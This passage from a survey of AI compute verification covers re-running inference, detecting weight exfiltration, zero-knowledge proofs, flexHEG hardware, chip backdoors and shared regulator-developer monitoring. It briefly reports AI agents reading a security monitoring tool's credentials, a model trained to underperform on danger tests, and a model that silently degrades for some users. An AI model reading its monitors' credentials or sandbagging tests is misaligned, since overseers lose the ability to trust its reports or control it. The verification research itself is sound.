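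One remedy is to reproduce the original order of additions exactly. Cankaya argues that a prover can do this without slowing its servers if it avoids operations whose order depends on chance and records the exact weights, the chip model, the software versions, the division of work among chips and the batch size. During inference, only the batch size, a single number, changes from one pass to the next. The re-run doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya has reproduced the order of additions in software for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, although the emulator isn't yet optimised for speed. *ReplayAudit* cites another system, Hawkeye, that reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

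*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that settings that make training exactly repeatable slowed it by between 1.6% and 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, mostly because of one part of the backward pass. On 10,000 chips, that would be like losing between 160 and 820 of them. These figures apply when each GPU handles different examples. When several GPUs split a single layer, as they often do for larger models, the existing repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth for one type of exchange by 64–89%, and the paper proposes writing new software for it.

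The other remedy is to tolerate small differences. In DiFR, a 2025 method that Cankaya discusses, the verifier feeds the recorded reply through the declared model all at once, as if it were a prompt, and checks how well the reply matches what that model would have produced. This is much faster than generating the reply again token by token, and one early difference no longer affects everything after it. The method can detect when a provider has rounded its model's weights to save money, as well as any other change that affects the numbers at least as much.

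The tolerance has to be wider than the differences between honest runs and narrower than the smallest change the verifier wants to catch. In practice, the verifier can find the lower limit by running honest jobs on several kinds of hardware and measuring how far apart the results are. A tolerance that is too loose lets a cheat alter the results unnoticed, and one that is too tight causes false alarms. Even at one false alarm per 10,000 honest checks, a verifier making 3,000 such checks has a 26% chance of at least one.

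### Stolen weights

That room for error matters to developers because an intruder who controls an inference server could try to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking replies. These would look like normal customer traffic to a firewall. A re-run can show whether the model would have given those replies, so the intruder can hide data only in the variation the verifier tolerates. According to Cankaya, the 2025 paper *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lowered the limit on such hidden traffic by orders of magnitude compared with earlier work, by statistically analysing re-runs that don't match exactly.

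As a rough calculation, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a site sends out 10 megabytes of replies a second. An intruder who could use all of that capacity would steal the weights in about 28 hours. If re-running samples limited the intruder to 1% of it, the theft would take almost four months, and at 0.01% it would take about 32 years.

The developer doesn't need anyone's permission to run this check, and it already has the weights and a record of the requests. It can start with loose tolerances and tighten them as it learns how much its servers vary, whereas two hostile states would have to negotiate every change. The check wouldn't help against a thief who copies the weights from storage or steals a disk.

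### Re-running pieces of a training run

A verifier can check part of a training run by starting from a saved checkpoint, repeating the next stretch with the recorded data, and seeing whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run is normally impractical. *ReplayAudit* and two other papers from 2026 apply this partial replay to companies that pay someone else to train a model.

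*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme that divides the model into blocks of layers. During the run, the provider records what passes from each block to the next and gives the customer hashes of these records. Afterwards, the customer can choose any block and any stretch of the run to check. The hashes show whether the stored data has changed since the run, but checking that the provider did the calculations correctly takes a re-run.

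Because results differ between machines, a verifier must also decide how large a difference to accept here. The simplest test measures the distance between the recorded weights and the re-run weights at the end of a stretch of training. *OVIG* (2026) points out that this reduces the whole stretch to one number, and that longer stretches give a dishonest provider more room to cheat. Its own test compares the gradients, the corrections that the backward pass calculates for the weights, and sets the acceptable difference from measurements of honest runs on different hardware.

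All three are designed for a customer and a service provider. Inspecting a rival state's largest training run would also require keeping the re-run secret from the inspectors and finding space for the records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that each saved copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. They consider this modest for a frontier cluster, but checking a random step from months earlier would require either keeping every step or rebuilding that step from an older checkpoint.

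### Zero-knowledge proofs

The closed environment is needed only because somebody has to look at the prover's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would make it unnecessary, because it shows cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly but reveals nothing about the secret inputs. The prover shows that it knows some secret w for which C(x, w) = y, where x might be a user's question, y the reply, w the model's weights, and C the calculation that a model of this design performs. The verifier learns that the reply came from the weights the prover committed to, without seeing them.

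The obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. ZKML, an early system for ordinary processors, took about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, to prove one result from a model with 81 million weights. The later, GPU-based zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 for a model with 13 billion weights reading 2,048 tokens. Reading that text requires about 2 × 13 billion × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ operations, which an A100 running at 40% of its maximum speed completes in under half a second. The proof therefore took nearly 2,000 times as long as the work itself.

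These proofs are too slow for a chat service, but they look far more practical for random checks, since 100 A100s could produce 3,000 of them in about seven hours. Cankaya likewise argues that a verifier can already get useful guarantees if it can run hundreds or thousands of checks per audit. However, frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and their prompts can be much longer than 2,048 tokens.

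Some newer systems reduce the work by proving only parts of a calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the prover commits to the values at every boundary between chunks of the model, then has to prove a random selection of chunks, plus those that handle the question or the reply. Neighbouring chunks share a committed value, so the prover can't use one value as the output of a chunk and a different one as the input to the next. Sampling can still miss a single bad chunk. If the verifier picks eight of 80 eligible chunks, it has a 10% chance of picking the bad one.

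Memory is a problem even for very small models. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) calculates that a simple design, which rehashes the weights inside every proof, would need at least 10.9 billion entries per proof for a model with 600 million weights. At the paper's figure of about 48 bytes per entry, that is about 525 gigabytes. This result led to a different way of committing to the model.

Rounding is a problem here too. These proofs work with exact whole numbers, so most systems convert the model first and then prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The conversion hardly affects quality. For one model with 13 billion weights, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528. But the converted model will sometimes choose a different token, so a verifier must again tolerate mismatches. Most systems also reveal the model's design, including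 its number of layers, which a developer may regard as a trade secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a scheme for training that they think avoids both problems. Before a run, the developer would publish hashes of its training procedure, data and starting weights. During the run, the GPUs would hash six intermediate results for every layer at every step, while network taps independently hashed the traffic between servers. An auditor could then choose a step for the developer to repeat on its own GPUs. The developer would produce a zero-knowledge proof that the results fit the published hashes and that a random sample of the individual calculations was correct in the number format the GPUs use. The taps are needed because otherwise every hash would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for work that never took place.

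They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Baker and colleagues earlier reported an estimate that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the 2–10% estimate covers what happens during training, mainly making the run repeatable and hashing the results, and leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. It also applies the slowdown seen on eight GPUs to a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 16,000.

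The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only part of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a usable proof of concept to take about 36 months, so their title somewhat overstates what they have shown. They make a good case that earlier cost estimates don't rule the idea out, but nobody has measured the values in their table of targets.

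### Whether to verify only inference first

Because inference is much easier to check than training, some researchers want to start there. The best-known version is Plan A, the AI 2040 project's proposed agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would monitor nearly all of each country's AI chips, at first to confirm that they ran only inference. Verified training would come later. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, an engineering company that works on network taps, gives a similar example of a claim it wants to make provable: "This compute is only being used for inference and not training."

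This order makes technical sense because anyone with the fixed model and the conversation so far, both easy to identify, can reproduce a chatbot's reply, while the final weights of a training run depend on all the data and calculations that came before. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* tries to turn this difference into a test. It defines a property, compartmentalization, that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. It argues that no datacentre could pass the test while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to cheat. The developer wouldn't have to reveal confidential information.

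The checks might not have to be perfect either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists several measures and argues that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a new checkpoint disappears before anyone can copy it in full. Another is to re-run enough outputs to cut hidden traffic to below 0.01% of capacity. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around such limits if AI itself doesn't greatly speed up the research, but that condition is very uncertain in late 2026.

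*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 1 December 2026) warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into that approach. The disagreement is over how much to invest in verifying inference and how much in verifying training. Lui sees some use in inference-only verification and doesn't call for a rush into verifying training. Inference-only checks could support a global pause on training. Checks on training, for example that no run exceeds an agreed number of operations, are arguably harder to build but would allow some training to continue.

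That difference affects what governments could agree to. If the only available tool is inference checks, which confirm that no training is taking place, a treaty has to ban training at every monitored site. Two governments that would accept a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but not a complete halt, could not verify compliance with that limit and might sign nothing.

Inference and training are also harder to separate than the phrase "inference-only" suggests. A monitored site could use an approved model to generate the answers for reinforcement learning, which is ordinary inference, and keep accurate records, while a smaller, unmonitored site did the training. The plan therefore depends on controlling what leaves the monitored sites and on finding nearly all the others. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that auditors would watch at least 98.5% of China's chips. If a country had two million H100-class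 chips, the other 1.5% would be 30,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a month, three times the EU's threshold.

Lifland also warns that if restrictions only delayed training runs, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and AI could advance very suddenly once training resumed. Rivals might also steal the unused discoveries. Lifland therefore wants companies to disclose how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and auditors to verify the figures. A test that only separates inference from training couldn't verify them, since an AI agent improving training software is doing inference.

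Starting with inference still seems sensible, because inference verification is closer to working than training verification. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author has recommended grants for organisations developing inference verification, expects it to take one or two years, while the proposal for proving training would need about three years to reach even a proof of concept. Neither is available now. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, therefore concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacentres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The datacentres could reopen once verification was available.

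## Purpose-built verification hardware and trust in the chip

How soon such datacentres could reopen would depend partly on equipment that nobody has finished building. The methods described so far mostly work with chips designed for speed, and are limited by those chips' weaknesses. Hardware designed for verification could avoid some of these weaknesses, but somebody would have to trust that hardware too.

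The most detailed design is the flexHEG, the sealed second processor mentioned earlier as a source of signed receipts. Petrie and colleagues describe two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both chips from tampering.

### The parts of a flexHEG

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip it monitors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a secret design. A guarantee processor doesn't have to be nearly as fast, so its design could be published for outsiders to study. It needs a reliable clock, a signing key, and enough computing power to repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving it as much computing power as one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip, which would be enough to recheck about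 0.5% of the work.

In the same report's ideal design, an "interlock" sits on the chip's main data path, so that all data and instructions pass through it on their way in or out. A device attached at the side would have to request the contents of the chip's memory, and an attacker who had altered the circuit board might supply a false answer. With an interlock, the guarantee processor can read the traffic directly and stop it. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the AI chip's internal workings.

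But an interlock has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 over NVLink, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore recommends starting with the network card, which links a server to the rest of the cluster and handles up to 100 gigabytes a second. Network cards can already encrypt data, and a company can replace them without changing the GPU. However, NVLink traffic doesn't go through the network card, so this version would miss what the GPUs in a rack send one another. The card could read the GPUs' memory instead, but an attacker could fake those readings more easily.

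O'Gara and colleagues call a chip's enclosure tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly see that somebody has attacked it, and tamper-respondent if it reacts to an attack, for instance by erasing the keys inside. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors can detect within milliseconds. Another design derives the secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the mesh, so breaking the mesh destroys the key even if the power is off.

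Tamper evidence is enough for checking past work, as long as nobody could open a large number of enclosures unnoticed. A promise about future work is harder to protect, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break the enclosure and keep using the chip. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the chip when broken, perhaps with a burst of high voltage. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

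AI chips are difficult to seal in because they produce a lot of heat and sometimes need repairs. A Blackwell chip can give off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have only a 2.5% chance of a year without a failure. The rack could carry spare GPUs, or inspectors could supervise repairs, but either would add to the cost.

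The best enclosures on sale protect much smaller cryptographic processors. In 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the relevant US government standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that a state probably could.

The rules a flexHEG checks can change after installation. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. If five governments held keys and four had to sign, no government could impose a rule alone, but any two could block one. When the device only produces evidence, owners can ignore updates they dislike, because each signed statement shows which rules it covers.

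Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it received regular updates, for example every three months, so that owners would have to adopt new rules. Whoever signs the updates could then shut chips down by refusing to sign, which amounts to a kill switch. A fallback version that nobody can revoke would keep the chips running at reduced speed. But if that version had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

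### What a flexHEG could prove

Today's chips can sign a statement about the software they loaded, while a flexHEG's receipts would also cover the computation that followed. To make these receipts trustworthy, the developer's software would declare each operation as it ran, and the guarantee processor would repeat a sample of the operations to check the declarations. The declarations would form a map of the whole job, called a compute graph, which software could check against a rule.

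*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that the graph would grow by 10 kilobytes a second per chip, or 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips, which comes to about 2.6 petabytes in a 30-day month. The guarantee processors would therefore have to divide up the analysis or summarise the graph as they went. Counting operations this way is fairly simple, but recognising reinforcement learning or checking that a safety test ran properly still needs research.

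FlexHEGs could also control where a model runs. The guarantee processor could encrypt the weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them, and only with certain safeguards in place. Someone who copied the encrypted file to an unapproved machine couldn't run the model. This would prevent some rogue deployments, but not misuse of a copy running on an approved device.

A flexHEG could sign a test result proving that a model scored below a danger threshold, but the developer might have trained the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, especially if the developer's methods have to stay private.

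### Verifying which chips work together

A verifier needs to know which chips took part in a training run, as well as having an accurate count from each one. If a developer reports 1,000 chips but used another 9,000 on the same run, the total could be too low by a factor of ten even if every signed count is correct. O'Gara and colleagues propose "verifiable cluster configuration" to deal with this.

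A cluster's management software already shows which devices are connected, but the operator controls that software, and a single switch or network card sees only its immediate neighbours. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves each AI chip, so that a chip can join a job only if it has the right keys. With flexHEGs, this could work as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices need to communicate.
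2. Each guarantee processor gets the public keys of the devices it will send data to, either from a stored table or from an outside authority that can approve or refuse the connection.
3. Each guarantee processor creates a temporary key for its outgoing data and sends it, encrypted, to those devices alone.
4. The receiving devices use the temporary key to decrypt the data, which no other device can read.

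If the verifier runs the outside authority, it gets a list of the chips that could have taken part. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, equivalent to 300 chips in a cluster of 10,000. Dedicated circuits should reduce this overhead, and Blackwell GPUs can already encrypt NVLink.

The keys could also limit the size of a cluster. In a "fixed set", chips communicate quickly within their group but only slowly outside it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, discusses a proposal to limit outside traffic to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 on an H100's NVLink. A broken chip in a fixed set is hard to replace. An "adjustable cap" instead limits how many other chips each chip can communicate with, and a regulator can raise or lower that limit.

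O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to defeat chip-level networking limits across a whole cluster. The limits also work only if large training runs need fast connections. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and considers chip-level networking limits speculative. Recording which chips communicated, without restricting them, would still help a verifier complete its account of compute use.

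### Finding a backdoor in the hardware

In 2025, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether it could trust NVIDIA's chips. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company after the United States lifted export restrictions on its H20 chip. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the agency demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor.

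David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, answered in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He gave as a cautionary example the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. O'Gara and colleagues recount that concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept the chip from wide use.

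When NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, it made a similar denial that also covered tracking hardware. This is consistent with the service's reliance on software, but overseas cloud companies that now have to install that software may not care much about the difference between hardware and software.

NVIDIA's denial may well be true, but a foreign government can't confirm it while the chip's design is secret. NVIDIA also holds the keys needed to approve new firmware, so even after an inspection it could change how a chip behaves.

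Ansari thinks the most serious threat from a state is a backdoor planted during design or manufacture, because it could reach every chip in a production run. A state's laboratories could also open and alter individual chips after delivery, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive.

Baker and colleagues outline how a verifier could look for a backdoor of this kind:

1. The maker discloses the chip's design, or at least the part that handles security.
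2. The verifier picks chips at random, strips away their layers one at a time, and scans each layer with an electron microscope.
3. Software reconstructs the circuit from the scans and compares it with the disclosed design.
4. Experts search the design itself for backdoors, since a chip that faithfully copies a malicious design would pass the comparison.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning different layers on different copies. Scanning destroys the chips, and its cost depends on how common the backdoor is. If every chip has it, a single complete scan could reveal it. If 1% have it, a 95% chance of including an affected chip requires a sample of 300, by the formula from the previous section, or $9 million worth of chips at $30,000 each. If 0.1% have it, the sample rises to 3,000 chips, or $90 million. Splitting the layers among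 copies would also work badly for a rare backdoor, because the affected layer might be scanned on a clean chip.

These figures assume that the examiners always recognise a backdoor when they scan one. Baker and colleagues list how to compare a scanned chip with its design as an open research problem.

A verifier can also choose equipment that is harder to sabotage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests running the same checks on three guarantee processors from different makers and accepting the majority result. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed could use FPGAs. The buyer configures the circuits of these chips after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory can't know which circuit to attack. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sending out 200 million tokens a second would produce about 40 gigabytes of traffic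 a second, which off-the-shelf hardware could handle.

The prover fears instead that the verifier's device might spy on it or shut down its machines. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, open designs, oversee the devices' manufacture, and take a random sample apart. The devices could also work offline, so that nobody could easily send a command to many of them at once. FlexHEGs that need regular updates could still receive them by hand or over a one-way link.

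### Six layers of evidence

Because any single device could turn out to be compromised, Baker and colleagues propose combining six sources of evidence with different weaknesses:

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' own records and signatures | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest taps need redesigned networking hardware |
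| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical readings, combined with re-running declared work | Limited precision; needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report violations | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to inspectors | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

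Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Combining layers provides a backup if one fails. If three layers each independently missed a violation 20% of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But two technical layers might fail together if, for example, the same compromised supplier made parts for both.

The human layers are less likely to share such a fault, and they can also expose attacks on the technical layers. An attacker needs people to design a backdoor or tamper with a sensor, and any of them might talk. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, the Llama 3 paper 529 and the Gemini paper 1,254. A state could use a much smaller, carefully vetted group for a secret project, and may need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

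The human layers would also take the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. External devices avoid some of these problems because their makers can put security ahead of speed.

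### What is ready, and what it would cost

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections are ready now. Software-based location checks and a register of chips need engineering but no fundamental research. FlexHEGs, compute meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training are among the tools a treaty would need most, but they still require research and lack working prototypes.

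Parts of Ansari's April 2026 assessment need updating. Ansari wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs using several GPUs, but NVIDIA now supports up to eight in one protected area. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power readings, but the tests described earlier have begun to provide them. Neither development changes the rating for flexHEGs.

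How long new equipment would take depends largely on whether it can work with chips already in datacentres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gave these estimates in April 2025:

| Change | Suitable for existing datacentres? | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that uses the chips' existing attestation features | Yes, on chips that have them | Relatively short, but weak against physical attacks |
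| Tamper-evident enclosure | Yes | 1–3 years |
| Guarantee processor in a replacement network card | Yes, with the operator's cooperation | 2–4 years if integration is straightforward |
| Guarantee processor built into the AI chip | No | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development |

Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that meters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Counting from April 2026, that would put widespread use between late 2031 and spring 2034. The flexHEG designers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

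Developing a flexHEG would cost little compared with the chips it would monitor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a major independent effort costing $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the separate parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding integration. By contrast, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. They mention grants of $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware mechanisms.

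Developers would also have to accept the cost of installing and running the devices. The flexHEG designers roughly guess that an increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, and 5% if regulations require it. For a $30,000 chip, 1–2% is only $300 to $600, which would have to cover the guarantee processor, the enclosure and any extra maintenance.

The equipment engineers have built so far is much simpler than a full flexHEG. One early prototype measures power at high resolution. The engineering company Amodo has set up GPU servers with built-in sensors for security research, and supplied the current-sensing hardware for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* in November.

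Other groups are working on pieces that could supply parts of a verification system. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the AI safety organisation FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a prototype from Roy Rinberg of Harvard that deals with differences between repeated runs of a model. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build more prototypes. This work hasn't included a test of a guarantee processor on the data path of a working AI cluster.

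At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND also outlined a proposal that would avoid retrofitting or replacing datacentre hardware. It would test what the chips hold in memory, or require proof that they have erased it, and use the results to establish what a datacentre is doing.

Chips without built-in verification features will remain in use for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects full flexHEGs to arrive mainly in new chips, though partial versions may be possible on older ones. In the meantime, a treaty would have to rely largely on measures outside the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a system in which every chip covered by an agreement is in a facility monitored by cameras, power and network measurements, and inspectors who initially have continuous physical access. The operator has to switch off any hardware for which these measures can't provide enough assurance,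 and the verifier keeps checking that it stays off.

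## Can one system serve both regulators and developers?

Governments that haven't signed a treaty have little reason to pay for cameras, meters and inspectors at every AI datacentre. But developers already worry about theft and sabotage. If the equipment that protects a developer also produced the evidence a regulator needs, companies might install much of it before any law required them to.

Aarne, a researcher at IAPS, made a version of this argument in a talk in May 2025. Companies were planning many new datacentres and trying to make them secure, and Aarne proposed that they treat verifiability as one of the security properties. A datacentre is verifiable in this sense if its operator or a user can prove to third parties how it is set up and what it is running. Attestation and confidential computing already allow this for single machines. Aarne would extend them to the whole site and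 add tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. An AI company could then prove at any moment that it was meeting its security requirements, and states might later use the same tools to check each other.

Aarne relies mainly on commercial demand, since customers trust a service more if they can check it. Ruiloba Portilla, whom Aarne mentored, adds benefits for the developer's own security, such as detecting firmware that a supplier or intruder has altered. But for one system to serve both a regulator and a security team, four things have to be true:

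1. Both need a complete and truthful record of what ran.
2. In both cases, someone who controls the software may lie.
3. Evidence strong enough to use against a dishonest owner is also strong enough to expose an intruder.
4. The security benefits give developers a reason to install the system before a law requires it.

The argument works best for records of which software and models ran. It works worst for expensive physical protection, which mostly benefits outsiders.

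### One record for different questions

A regulator and a security team can use the same record to answer different questions. Ruiloba Portilla separates producing a verified record of server activity from producing disclosures based on it. Cankaya likewise separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, so the same records could show whether a site did any training or whether it ran only approved models.

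A gap in the record of compute use should worry both regulators and developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company unable to account for its compute may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead its auditors.

The obvious difficulty is that a security team needs to know within minutes who launched a job, while a regulator enforcing a limit on training may need only monthly totals. When someone diverts 500 chips, the loss is about 42 chip-hours if the team finds out after five minutes, but 360,000 chip-hours if it finds out from a monthly total.

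A system built for the developer can also serve the regulator, because software can add up its detailed records into monthly totals. The reverse doesn't work, because re-running samples weeks later might satisfy a regulator, but by then an intruder could have left.

Some slower checks can help a security team if they also slow the intruder. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that many datacentre operators take hours to days to respond to an incident. Their method re-runs a model's replies to limit how fast an intruder can smuggle out its weights. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, it cut the hidden traffic to less than 0.5% of the total. At that rate, a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days.

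Regulators and developers also differ over how much the record has to cover. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all the company's critical development activities. Anthropic plans to have AI search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Limiting the records to critical activities makes sense for a security team with limited time, but a regulator trying to rule out an undeclared training run would need records of everything else too.

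Regulators and developers might want different alarms. A regulator that restricts only training would prefer a classifier that recognises training, while a developer's security team would prefer a monitor that flags any undeclared job, like the one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Both could use the same sensor, but they would need different software to interpret its readings.

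### Dishonest owners and intruders

A dishonest owner can do almost everything a hacker can do. The owner has administrator rights on every server and can also open the racks, replace sensors and choose who guards the building. A record that the owner can't falsify should therefore be safe from an intruder who has only administrator rights.

The exception is an intruder who takes over the verifier's own equipment. A regulator's computers are outside the owner's control, but a company's security team often works on the same network as the people it monitors. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Accurate sensors are of little use if an intruder can turn off the alerts or edit the list of approved jobs.

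Sharing the system could make it harder for an intruder to change the developer's records unnoticed. If the developer's recorders sent hashes of their data to an outside verifier every few minutes, the intruder would have to compromise the verifier too. But if both parties rely on the same recorder, a flaw in it could mislead them both.

The cost of such strong evidence is a more serious problem. A developer that trusts its guards and technicians can attest ordinary servers and copy its logs to a machine that few people can access, without sealed enclosures or a rival's inspectors. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it might be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

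Anthropic's work so far fits this pattern. It built a prototype of a highly secure research environment, mainly to test how much the restrictions would slow its staff. It did not focus on corresponding physical controls, but has since added physical security to its goals because it is building more of its own datacentres. A regulator that distrusted the owner would need the physical controls from the start.

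The two purposes overlap most where existing hardware is good enough. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify some international agreements with existing hardware, but other agreements would require major investment in new infrastructure. Developers have much less reason to pay for that infrastructure.

### What developers would gain

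The best evidence that developers will install such systems voluntarily comes from Anthropic's work on verifying inference. By October 2026, the company had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of model weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has already caught one very rare and harmless fault.

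Verification can help developers find faults. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a check that detects any departure from a model's expected behaviour will reveal bugs as well as attacks. Verification could also help developers satisfy customers and regulators. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents attested servers as a way to protect users' data as well as the company's models. Harack argues that one verification system could show compliance with company standards, national law and international agreements, which would make each cheaper to comply with.

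Preventing the theft of chip time probably wouldn't justify the cost of verification for a developer. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips cost $14.4 million a month. If verification slowed them by 2%, the developer would lose $288,000 a month. Someone who diverted 500 chips for a month would take $720,000 worth of chip time, so the system would have to prevent a theft of that size every two and a half months to cover the slowdown. Developers have a better reason to pay for protection against stolen model weights or a sabotaged large training run, either of which could cost them far more.

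Verification also competes with simpler security work. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a deadline for its more ambitious security projects from May to September so that it could first work on a long list of ordinary improvements, which it judged would do more for safety.

A developer also has little reason to produce evidence against itself. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to the document published with the model in June, Fable's performance would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. A security check that compares replies with the company's approved set-up would find nothing wrong, because the company chose this behaviour, but a customer might still want proof of whether it was happening.

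Customers or the law could require such proof. Private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use confidential virtual machines. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could check these services much as a user's app does when it connects. But as Aarne notes, much of the technology lacks standards, and without precise standards a government can't require it by law or write it into an agreement.

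### New secrets and closer surveillance

A complete record of an AI company's work is worth stealing because it may include users' prompts, training data and the settings of unreleased models. Storing it in one place gives an intruder a single target. From totals alone, such as 10,000 chips used for three months on one run, a rival could estimate that the next model had taken about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff", and warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could give away other strategic information.

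One answer is to leave the data where it is and release only hashes and the results of checks. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. The parties inspected a program together, then ran it on data that each kept secret from the others. Secrecy also protects the verifier, because its tests may contain dangerous knowledge and a company that saw them in advance could prepare for them. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today, but Brundage and colleagues noted in January that the trials had covered only small, non-production systems.

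Another answer is to measure less. A slow power meter can't leak a user's prompt, which is an advantage when the parties are rivals.

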